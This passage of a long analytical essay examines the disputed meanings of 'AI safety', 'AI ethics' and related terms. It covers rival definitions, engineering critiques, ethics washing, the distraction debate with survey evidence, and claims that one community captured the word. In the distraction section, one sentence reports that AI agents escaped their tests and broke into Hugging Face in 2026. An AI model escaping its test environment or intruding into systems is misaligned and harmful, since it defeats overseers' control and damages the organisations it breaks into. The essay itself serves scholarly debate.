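On the explanatory purpose, they point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for spotting strange inputs, or for working out what goes on inside a network, have no special link to catastrophe. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training data, and a definition built on catastrophe would separate those two problems. The engineering conception would exclude theoretical questions that have been central from the beginning, such as whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power whatever its goals. A definition broader than harm reduction would fail to capture what the projects have in common.

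Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their preferred definition with only two rivals, which weakens their case. "Unintended harm", the meaning that Lin and colleagues prefer, also covers hiring, cars and runaway agents, and it explains why those problems call for different tools from the ones that stop thieves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that any narrower concept would miss important connections. They may be right about security, since hackers do cause crashes, but one field can be connected to another without including it.

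For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the research community. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and politicians choose experts by how much they know about preventing harm. The "Catastrophic Scenario" is the same except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the "Engineering Scenario", projects have to use recognisable engineering methods and experts have to be engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both restrictions would leave the world less safe, because they would exclude good projects and knowledgeable people before anyone had looked at their merits.

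They argue that the catastrophic conception selects for researchers' beliefs as well as for useful results. Two papers could report nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, but only one that explained how the experiment bears on future catastrophes would count as safety research. The researchers who write such explanations are mostly those who already believe in the catastrophic conception. They also worry about safetywashing, since a company could boast of its work on future catastrophes while resisting rules for its current products.

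### Does the ranking follow from the label?

The harm-reduction definition determines only which projects belong to the field, not how to rank them. A community could adopt it and still rank projects by fashion, ease of publication or donors' fears. The Safe Scenario does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that everyone in it ranks projects by merit. That stipulation almost guarantees their conclusion, because someone who picks the best projects from a long list can't do worse than someone equally good at picking who sees only part of the list.

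The comparison also leaves out people who work on harm outside "the AI safety community". Researchers could still study biased hiring under the name of ethics. The narrow label does damage only if funders and officials look for help exclusively under the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this happens, and it may, but a definition can't establish how institutions behave.

The other side worries that a broad field would leave too few resources for work on rare but extreme risks. Suppose one project has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive, and another, to improve car brakes, is certain to save 500. The first saves 800 lives on average, so reviewers should choose it. But nobody can measure a chance of one in ten million. If the reviewers guess one in a hundred million instead, the average falls to 80, and if they guess one in a million, it rises to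 8,000. Reviewers choosing between a certain 500 lives and an estimate that could be 80 or 8,000 may well choose the brakes every time.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this worry and reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. In the Safe Scenario, it would still get priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it wouldn't, in which case the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous of the two.

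That answers anyone who thinks the broad definition itself devalues extinction risk. It doesn't help much if reviewers are biased towards what they can measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this to argue for the broad conception, but it also gives some support to the worry that work on extreme risks will lose funding. A fairly easy fix is to use the broad word and set aside part of the money for extreme risks. Medicine includes both pandemics and sore throats, and a health ministry can still have a separate budget for pandemics.

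### What the broadest meaning still leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "all work aimed at reducing harm" still leaves out some of the good that people could do about AI. It excludes questions of power and legitimacy, such as who had the right to put a machine in charge of a decision, and much work on accountability, whose main aim is justice for people that an AI system has already harmed. It also excludes work on human flourishing, such as using technology for new forms of political representation. In their view, safety research assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can tell when it happens, so research that questions either assumption often falls outside the field.

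Under the harm-reduction conception, making the biased hiring tool less biased is safety research, but giving a rejected applicant an explanation she can use to challenge the decision isn't necessarily, if it does nothing to prevent the next bad decision. So even if everyone adopted that conception, the AI ethics community would have plenty of subjects that "safety" doesn't cover.

Deepak P. thinks this gap is dangerous. The rejected applicant usually has to prove that she was wronged, and she can't do that if the software gives no reasons. Deepak P. complains that nothing in the debates about AI safety would force a company to publish its code, the objectives it gave the system or the reasons for each decision. A discriminatory system could then pass as "safe AI" as long as nobody could see what it was doing. Deepak P. also sees a change in European law-making. In the European Union's first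 draft of its AI Act, from 2021, most mentions of safety concerned people's health and safety, while a press release about the deal in December 2023 promised that AI itself would be "safe". One sentence in a press release is poor evidence that the law's priorities had changed. But "safe" can describe either the machine or the people around it, and a company can more easily certify that the machine is safe.

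### Narrowed or diluted?

By 2024, people on opposite sides of the debate were complaining that someone had changed the meaning of "safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) includes both complaints.

Yudkowsky objected that the word had become too broad. Stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI gives fair loans are different projects, Yudkowsky told Albergotti, and should have different names. Yudkowsky also said that people in the field of AI bias mostly scorned the risk of extinction, and suspected they might be broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to end that work. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), whom he considered good at working through bureaucracies. Anthony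 Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, simply wanted people to name the problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the meaning of "safety" was becoming too narrow. According to Nelson, academic researchers and the companies' trust-and-safety teams had been the first to work out what safe algorithms required, and they had always used the word broadly, but the British government had tried to limit it to technical problems with future systems. Nelson thought the United States had kept the original meaning, which included teenagers' mental health, frauds against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

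These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's is about the phrase "AI safety" and Nelson's is about the word "safety" alone. Albergotti supports Yudkowsky, reporting that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase among themselves, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw their own work as a separate field. Yampolskiy's history also supports him. Nelson has the stronger case on the word "safety", because platforms and engineers were using it about software before most people had heard of superintelligence, and they had good reasons to keep using it when the software became AI.

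Another difficulty with the complaint about dilution is that *Concrete Problems*, one of the most influential broad treatments of AI safety, was not an attempt to destroy work on extinction. Some people in the existential-risk community now say that their own side welcomed the wider meaning around 2015, because a field that also dealt with crashing cars sounded more respectable. If so, their side gained respectability from the wider meaning, and it would be hard to accuse the people who later adopted it of stealing the word.

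Albergotti's own worries were practical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects American workers from physical harm. If it also had to stop discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions, Albergotti thought, it would do none of these jobs well. And if safety came to include the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures, conservatives might hear "AI safety" as "woke AI" and turn against work to prevent bioweapons too. The first point is about agencies more than words, since one word can cover the work of several agencies. The second was a reasonable forecast of how politicians would treat the label, and governments later began removing "safety" from the names of their institutes.

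People who mainly fear extinction have tried several replacements. "AGI safety" keeps the positive connotation of "safety" and narrows the subject, but its users often treat it as a synonym for "AI safety", which blurs the distinction. "AI existential safety", or "x-safety", is more exact. At a summer school, Krueger (2023) used it in *AI Existential Safety* to mean work on preventing human extinction by out-of-control AI, and the Future of Life Institute has asked researchers for their "interests relevant to AI existential safety". Others switched to "alignment", as in the online discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, though that term has problems too. The half-joking "AI notkilleveryoneism" is the hardest to dilute because it clearly excludes issues such as fair lending, but it is hard to imagine a government adopting it.

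None of these has displaced the general phrase. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026, still used it for people who fear superintelligence. The headline makes sense only because "safety" has two meanings, one that names the movement and one that Reason uses to judge it. A community that consistently called its work "existential safety" would give critics much less to complain about, but it would lose the advantage of a word that nobody can be against.

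### The engineers' complaint

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", or taking the terms of safety engineering, an older discipline, and stripping them of their content. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the engineers' definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which comes from an international standard. Under this definition, somebody must decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone can say whether a product is safe.

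The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed such limits for nuclear power. His upper bound was one death per 10,000 people per year, about the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Engineers then turn the limit into requirements for particular parts. On one common scale, a protective device at the lowest level may fail in up to one in ten of the emergencies in which it is needed, and a device at the highest level in up to one in 10,000.

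A "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its limit in a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework for advanced models uses safety cases to help set targets, when they are supposed to show that a system has met targets someone else set. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas in AI it usually means typing prompts into a model to see whether it produces anything harmful.

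They are especially critical of tests for "general" safety. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. By that standard, METR and the Youth AI Safety Institute were right to test for different dangers, and the question of whether a chatbot is safe is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and for what use. The looser usage also has a political drawback. US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and immediately called for reliable power plants, which an engineer would see as the result of worrying about safety.

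Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticize the companies and the existential-risk community, but the harm-reduction conception also has trouble meeting their standard. That conception sets no limits either, and it covers harms for which engineers have no failure rates, such as an insulting stereotype or the use of an artist's work without consent.

The first of two good replies to the engineers is that their methods may not transfer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety engineering assumes that people explicitly wrote the system's rules. A modern AI system learns its rules from data and stores them as billions of numbers that nobody can read. This is a fair objection to copying old methods unchanged, but not to setting a tolerable level of risk first. An engineer may say that a system whose rules nobody can inspect isn't fit for dangerous work.

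The other reply is that no failure rate is tolerable for a superintelligent system. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to keep the number at zero, because nobody could recover from even one failure of such a system. They also admit that zero is impossible, so someone has to choose a number, and Starr's limit shows why that is hard. If AI had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be at the upper bound that Starr proposed for nuclear power, but hardly anyone in the existential-risk community would call that safe. The individual figure leaves out what engineers call "societal risk", the probability of a single event that kills many people. Engineers have set limits on it for other technologies, but nobody with the authority to do so has set one for AI.

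## Ethics: from a branch of philosophy to the name of a camp

How much risk a technology may impose, and on whom, is an ethical question in the ordinary sense. In arguments about AI, however, "ethics" has at least three meanings. It can mean moral philosophy applied to AI, such as asking whether a machine should ever decide who gets bail. It can mean a published list of principles, in which a company or government promises, for example, to be fair and transparent. It can also mean the research community concerned with fairness and accountability. Someone who works on ethics in one sense may reject or ignore it in another. A philosopher may think companies' principles are worthless, and a researcher who measures bias in hiring software may have no interest in moral theory.

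Philosophers often start from a case that no rule covers. Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, once noticed a sign taped to a railway station till, telling the cashier to smile when giving change. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) argues that a smile given on orders is worth little, and that people who invented such smiles shouldn't be surprised to have invented chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. On his account, blaming the chatbots lets people avoid looking at themselves. This argument would be of little use to a company that wanted a checklist.

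### The boom in principles

Companies and governments published a lot of checklists in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents with principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain produced 34 between them, while African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into 11 principles:

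| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the words counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence (not doing harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, common good |
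| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

"Safety" is only one of several words here for not doing harm, which makes it a part of ethics. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition reverses this by making work on reducing bias a part of safety.) The collection also included documents from groups that people now treat as opponents: the OpenAI Charter, the Future of Life Institute's AI Principles and three annual reports by the AI Now Institute. Jobin and colleagues counted them all as guidance on ethical AI.

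The documents agreed less than the counts suggest. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents often used the same word to mean different things. To make AI more transparent, nonprofits and data protection offices mainly called for audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The meaning of "privacy" also varied. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Chinese white paper from 2018 that accepted gathering more information about people than they had consented to, and an Indian discussion paper that called for the public to understand data collection well enough to give real consent.

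Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents and found that 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. They call this the "AI ethics boom" and tentatively attribute it in part to ProPublica's findings on software that predicts reoffending, the death of a person hit by an Uber self-driving car, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over personal data in election campaigns.

About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a few did both). Even among governments' own documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Just 2% of all the documents contained practical tools, such as a method for reducing bias in a model.

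### Ethics washing

Critics grew suspicious of so many promises with so little enforcement. They accused companies of ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing their conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, took the term from a talk Chris Marsden gave that year and argued that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation.

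Wagner describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. At the time, DeepMind was involved in a scandal over the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. According to Wagner, the speaker blamed the British government. Wagner also criticized the European Commission for planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already existed, so the Commission could have called for companies to respect it, and nobody can go to court over a breached guideline. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act, so the guidelines didn't permanently replace regulation there.

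To tell serious ethical commitments from empty ones, Wagner proposed six minimum conditions:

- The organisation involves everyone with a stake, early and regularly.
- It has some mechanism for independent outside oversight.
- It explains openly why it took its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
- It doesn't let ethics substitute for human rights.
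- It states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

These are useful because an accuser can check them without knowing anyone's motives. They can't detect every case, since a company could follow every procedure and still sell the same product. A lack of legal force doesn't prove bad faith either, because a trade union or a society of radiologists can't pass laws, and a guideline may be the most it can offer.

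By 2019 some critics had stopped distinguishing between ethics and its misuse. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this "ethics bashing" and attributes it to three misunderstandings. These critics treat moral philosophy as a public relations strategy, an alternative to political organising, or detached academic talk about problems that people have to solve in practice. Bietti answers that ethics is a form of inquiry, which doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation and can help people decide whether self-regulation, a new law or something else would be best.

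Bietti seems right about this, because the critics need ethics too. "Companies shouldn't pretend to be good" is a moral claim, and so is the claim that the public has a right to regulate them. But Bietti defends ethics as philosophers practise it, and that defence doesn't apply to an ethics board that never changes a decision.

Philosophers who take jobs at AI companies have since come under the same suspicion. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that companies typically hire them to rubber-stamp the latest project, and that it is naive to think these employers have a legitimate interest in ethics. This is harder to check than Wagner's complaint, because the claim about what the philosophers do is inferred from who pays them. A record of the changes they asked for and how often the company agreed would be better evidence.

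Companies seem to have co-opted the word "ethics" more than captured it. They borrowed its prestige, but university departments went on deciding who was a moral philosopher. Companies probably also diluted the word somewhat. If policymakers hear "ethics" and think of a company's advisory board, the word no longer refers to the inquiry Bietti has in mind.

### How "ethics" became a side

People contrasted "safety" with "ethics" before the current dispute, but the contrast meant something different. Yampolskiy's attack on "machine ethics" did not concern researchers who studied biased bail software.

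According to Bristow and colleagues, the current opposition hardened after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who studied AI's existing harms criticized the letter for putting speculative dangers first. The tension was already several years old, but now it was in the news, and "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were convenient names for the two sides.

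Bristow and colleagues object that "ethics" is a misleading name for one side. It makes ethics sound like a short list of faults in AI models, such as bias, when moral philosophy covers far more. It also hides the fact that the other side holds ethical views. Many of its members are influenced by longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. Whether longtermism is true is a question in moral philosophy, and philosophers have written a good deal on it.

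The two camps do tend to hold different moral views, but both sets of views belong to ethics. Bristow and colleagues see mainly utilitarian values in the work on extinction, which aims to protect as many people as possible, including people not yet born. The work on fairness gives priority to people who are badly off now, or aims at equality.

Müller and Spielkamp wrote the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the use of automated systems. They accept that future people matter but reject the way longtermists count them. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion people would then get to live. Longtermists would multiply the two and credit the project with ten billion lives. That is more than the number of people alive today, so by this calculation the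 project beats anything that helps only present people. Müller and Spielkamp object mainly that the 1% is somebody's judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials, and that on many moral views no benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

Both are reasonable objections to strong forms of longtermism, but they don't refute the fear of extinction, which doesn't depend on the trillion future people. On almost any moral view, someone who believes that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone now alive has enough reason to worry. The remaining question is how likely that is, and neither camp's name helps to answer it.

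Longtermist philosophers have a reasonable claim to the word "ethics" and might complain that fairness researchers captured it, since it now usually refers to the fairness camp. But there is little sign that this has hurt the longtermists' standing. They had "safety" and "alignment" to use instead, and Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermists receive outsized resources.

### "Responsible" and "trustworthy"

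Some organisations prefer "responsible AI" or "trustworthy AI", terms that date from the same boom as the principles and often appeared alongside "ethics". The collection by Jobin and colleagues includes documents on "responsible AI" from the Université de Montréal and the consultancies Accenture and PwC, and an EU expert group called its document *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. "Responsible" usually describes the people who build or use a system, while "trustworthy" describes the system. Neither word belongs to a camp, which is probably part of the appeal. Bristow and colleagues use "responsible AI" for everyone who works on the societal risks of AI.

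"Responsible" and "trustworthy" are at least as vague as the word they replace. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the reports of 18 committees that US states set up to examine AI. Fifteen gave responsible governance as a motive, but many of the recommendations were hard to act on. Alaska's committee, for example, proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without saying what would count as misuse. Reviewers also disagree about how to classify "trustworthy". Corrêa and colleagues put it in one category with safety, security and reliability, whereas Jobin and colleagues counted trust separately and put safety under not doing harm.

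Company bodies with these names have not always lasted. In spring 2019 Google announced an outside council on the "responsible development" of AI, then scrapped it within weeks after employees objected to one member. By March 2024 the company had also moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, which worked on AI ethics, into its Trust and Safety team, Albergotti reported, citing a spokesman's statement to Wired.

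Google did move a team that worked on ethics into "safety". But this was "safety" as social networks use the word, so the move is poor evidence that the existential-risk community had taken over. It also doesn't show whether the work suffered. The team might do the same reviews under a new manager, or it might remove spam instead. To find out, one would need to compare how many products the team changed or stopped before and after the move.

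### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Much of the bad feeling between the camps comes from a complaint that Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have limited attention, money and political energy for dealing with the harms of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of this away from harms that people already suffer.
3. So those harms get less than they otherwise would.

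In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". An essay published in Noema the next month warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the question of extinction had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

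Although attention is limited, attention to extinction doesn't necessarily come at the expense of attention to bias. It might instead draw attention away from tax policy or football. People who start reading about AI because they fear extinction might also learn about biased hiring tools. Whether one concern displaces the other is a question of fact, and many people on both sides have answered it without evidence.

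*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks risks by how well documented they are, with job losses and bias near the top, and argues that the speculative ones "divert attention to science fiction". Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show that speculative risks have diverted anyone's attention. The line between present and speculative harms has also shifted since then, because AI agents caused present harm in 2026 when they escaped their tests and broke into Hugging Face.

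Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific in samples balanced for gender and political ideology. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

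Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

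The headlines about extinction did affect people's views of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that they would also lower concern about immediate harms. This is how those ratings changed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
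|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one result is below that threshold, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis, since people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of immediate harm.

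The one awkward result is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the threshold. It is the largest change in the table, and critics of extinction talk would have predicted it. But it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

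The experiments test part of the second premise, the claim that talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms, and only for members of the public who had just read headlines. They don't test the possible effects of years of coverage. They also don't model scarcity very well, because participants can rate one danger eight out of ten and another nine. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank outcomes, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their main test uses ratings.

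Newspapers, donors and legislatures do have to choose between issues. An editor has one front page, and a committee has a fixed number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against a simple form of the distraction hypothesis about individuals, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

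*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage of AI risks concentrates on tangible social harms, such as misuse, misinformation and economic damage. In a study of US state committees by Migineishvili and colleagues, 61% of the committees' reports mentioned discrimination. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the academic papers used for comparison did. Talk of extinction can't have taken up much of these committees' time. Economic promise is more likely to have competed with harms such as discrimination for their attention, as the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks and found no risks in agriculture. The national politicians who heard most about extinction, in Congress and the British government, may have behaved differently.

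*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step and finds most of it unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.) The paper cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that governments still acted on present harms, but they don't rule out some distraction, since California's legislature had to spend time on the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom could veto it.

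Swoboda and colleagues note that funders went on supporting AI ethics organisations after extinction became a public issue. In 2021, for instance, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. The foundation clearly didn't lose interest, though it might have given more if nobody had talked about extinction.

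Müller and Spielkamp have a better case where both kinds of work draw on one budget. They worry that if research on existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment, companies will neglect chatbots' emotional manipulation of users. Swoboda and colleagues also accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. The claim that extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms looks weak. Competition for particular budgets and hearings is quite plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

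### Is ethics research too hard to build?

Some engineers make the opposite charge, that ethics researchers ask for things nobody can build. Roytburg and Miller call this the Scoping Argument. An engineer training a model can't do much with an instruction to make it "just" or "inclusive", because the instruction doesn't specify what to change in the data or the code.

The charge is fair for many lists of principles, since only 2% of those reviewed by Corrêa and colleagues came with practical tools. It applies less to the research community, where an engineer can compare a hiring tool's error rates for black and white applicants and try to close the gap. Lawmakers understood that kind of finding well enough, since half of the state committees' reports mentioned systems that work worse for some groups than for others.

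Roytburg and Miller think the two fields could help each other. They propose a shared test that a model would pass only if it both resisted jailbreaking and treated different groups fairly. Auditors looking for bias could use safety researchers' tools for working out what goes on inside a network. Safety researchers, who want AI systems to follow "human values", could borrow the methods that ethics researchers use to involve affected people in design. A combined test might be hard to agree on, because somebody would have to decide how unfair a model could be and still pass.

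Safety researchers have the same difficulty with vague goals. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Much of the fear of advanced AI rests on the idea that nobody knows how to write down exactly what people want. If that difficulty justifies more alignment research, an engineer can hardly dismiss work on justice because justice is hard to specify.

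Some of what ethics researchers ask for is not meant for engineers, because no change to a model could provide it. A rejected job applicant who wants to appeal, for example, needs a law that lets her do so and a person to hear the case.

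## Evidence on whether one community controls "safety"

In late 2022, the ill feeling between the camps came close to an accusation of capture. Timnit Gebru, who by then ran the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued in the WIRED essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that rich effective altruists, such as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, were steering AI research towards their own fears in the name of safety. The word "brand" implies that there are other brands of AI safety, so the title doesn't claim that anyone had taken over the term, though later critics went further.

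### The accusation and the main study behind it

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, asked whether AI safety might be "not a concept, but a community", and a rich and well-connected one that increasingly sets the terms of debate. The idea came from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) in *First Monday*. That study provides the most detailed support for the accusation.

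Ahmed and colleagues call this group an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who wants to learn about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and picks a career on the advice of people there. Later, while building language models at a tech company, the student reads papers on the same forums about making the models safer. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, would add the fellowships that place people in Congress.

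The student in this example never encounters another meaning of "safety". Its meaning could plausibly narrow in this way without anyone planning it or stopping others from using the word.

The study deliberately describes only one community, so it can't show that this community is unusual. AI ethics also has its own conferences, research centres, donors and senior figures who advise students on their careers, and most academic fields give prizes. To show that the existential-risk community recruits or closes ranks more than others, someone would have to examine a second field in the same way.

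Ahmed explained the study's origins in an interview with Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people at AI events who held these views, and wondered what would happen when Bankman-Fried's fortune reached them. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching. According to Ahmed, they saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it. Ahmed also kept meeting people wearing effective-altruist clothing who liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

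These anecdotes make the community look influential, but not in tight control of the term. A professor who takes the money and continues the same research hasn't adopted anyone's definition of safety. It would be stronger evidence of control if professors began describing old work as "AI safety" after getting a grant, or dropped topics that the donor didn't count as safety.

Jenna Burrell, the other editor, said that several of the issue's papers had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about a community or generalised too much about it. Burrell and Metcalf take this as a sign that computing journals and conferences discourage talk about power. They may be right, but reviewers also make these objections to weak papers. The issue's contributors also reviewed one another's work, so their papers faced friendlier reviewers than most papers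 do.

The critics disagree about who has captured the term. Gebru's essay was mainly about donors, while Ahmed and colleagues write about a community. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accuse the movement to build human-level AI of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability", as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* puts it. (TESCREAL is Torres's acronym for a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.) De et al. (2026), who study how companies talk about safety, describe it as a discourse shaped by "actors with the resources to steer public understanding". These groups overlap, but a company that advertises its products as safe is doing something different from a forum that teaches students to worry about extinction, so evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

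By late 2023 American politicians were using "safe AI" to cover bias and job losses as well as extinction, but Chen still worried that the word would push them towards audits and technical standards and away from asking who profits from people's data. If Chen is right, winning back the broad meaning of "safety" wouldn't help much. Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised black Americans safety from "lawless violence", by which it meant white mobs. Reformers then worked on making the police more professional, and found it harder to object to violence that followed the rules.

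### A community that is divided and rather separate

Interviews by the research nonprofit FAR.AI give some evidence on both sides. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 conversations with experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were more divided than an outsider might expect, which counts against the idea that they share a single doctrine. But the interviewer asked these experts on "AI safety" which line of research would reduce existential risk the most, and what they had done to prevent "the catastrophe" in an imagined good future. The interviewer and the experts apparently shared the assumption that AI safety is about preventing such a catastrophe.

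Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who feared extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them escape academia's baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. Insularity can also limit a community's control over the word "safety", though critics often mention the two together as if one were a symptom of the other. People who publish on their own forums and award their own prizes leave university departments free to mean what they like by the word. Their insularity becomes a problem for outsiders only when someone with money or authority looks to those forums for the definition of safety.

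### Who pays for the field

The funding of AI safety is easier to check than its culture, but the figures are rough. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who want grants or jobs in the field, was last updated on 1 November. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice because one funder passes it to another. A copy on LessWrong estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, but lacks figures for the foundation's unpublished AI safety grants.

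Individual grants give a clearer idea of the scale:

- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. That brings Coefficient's grants to it since March 2025 to more than $34 million, going by the list in Epoch AI's *Support us*.
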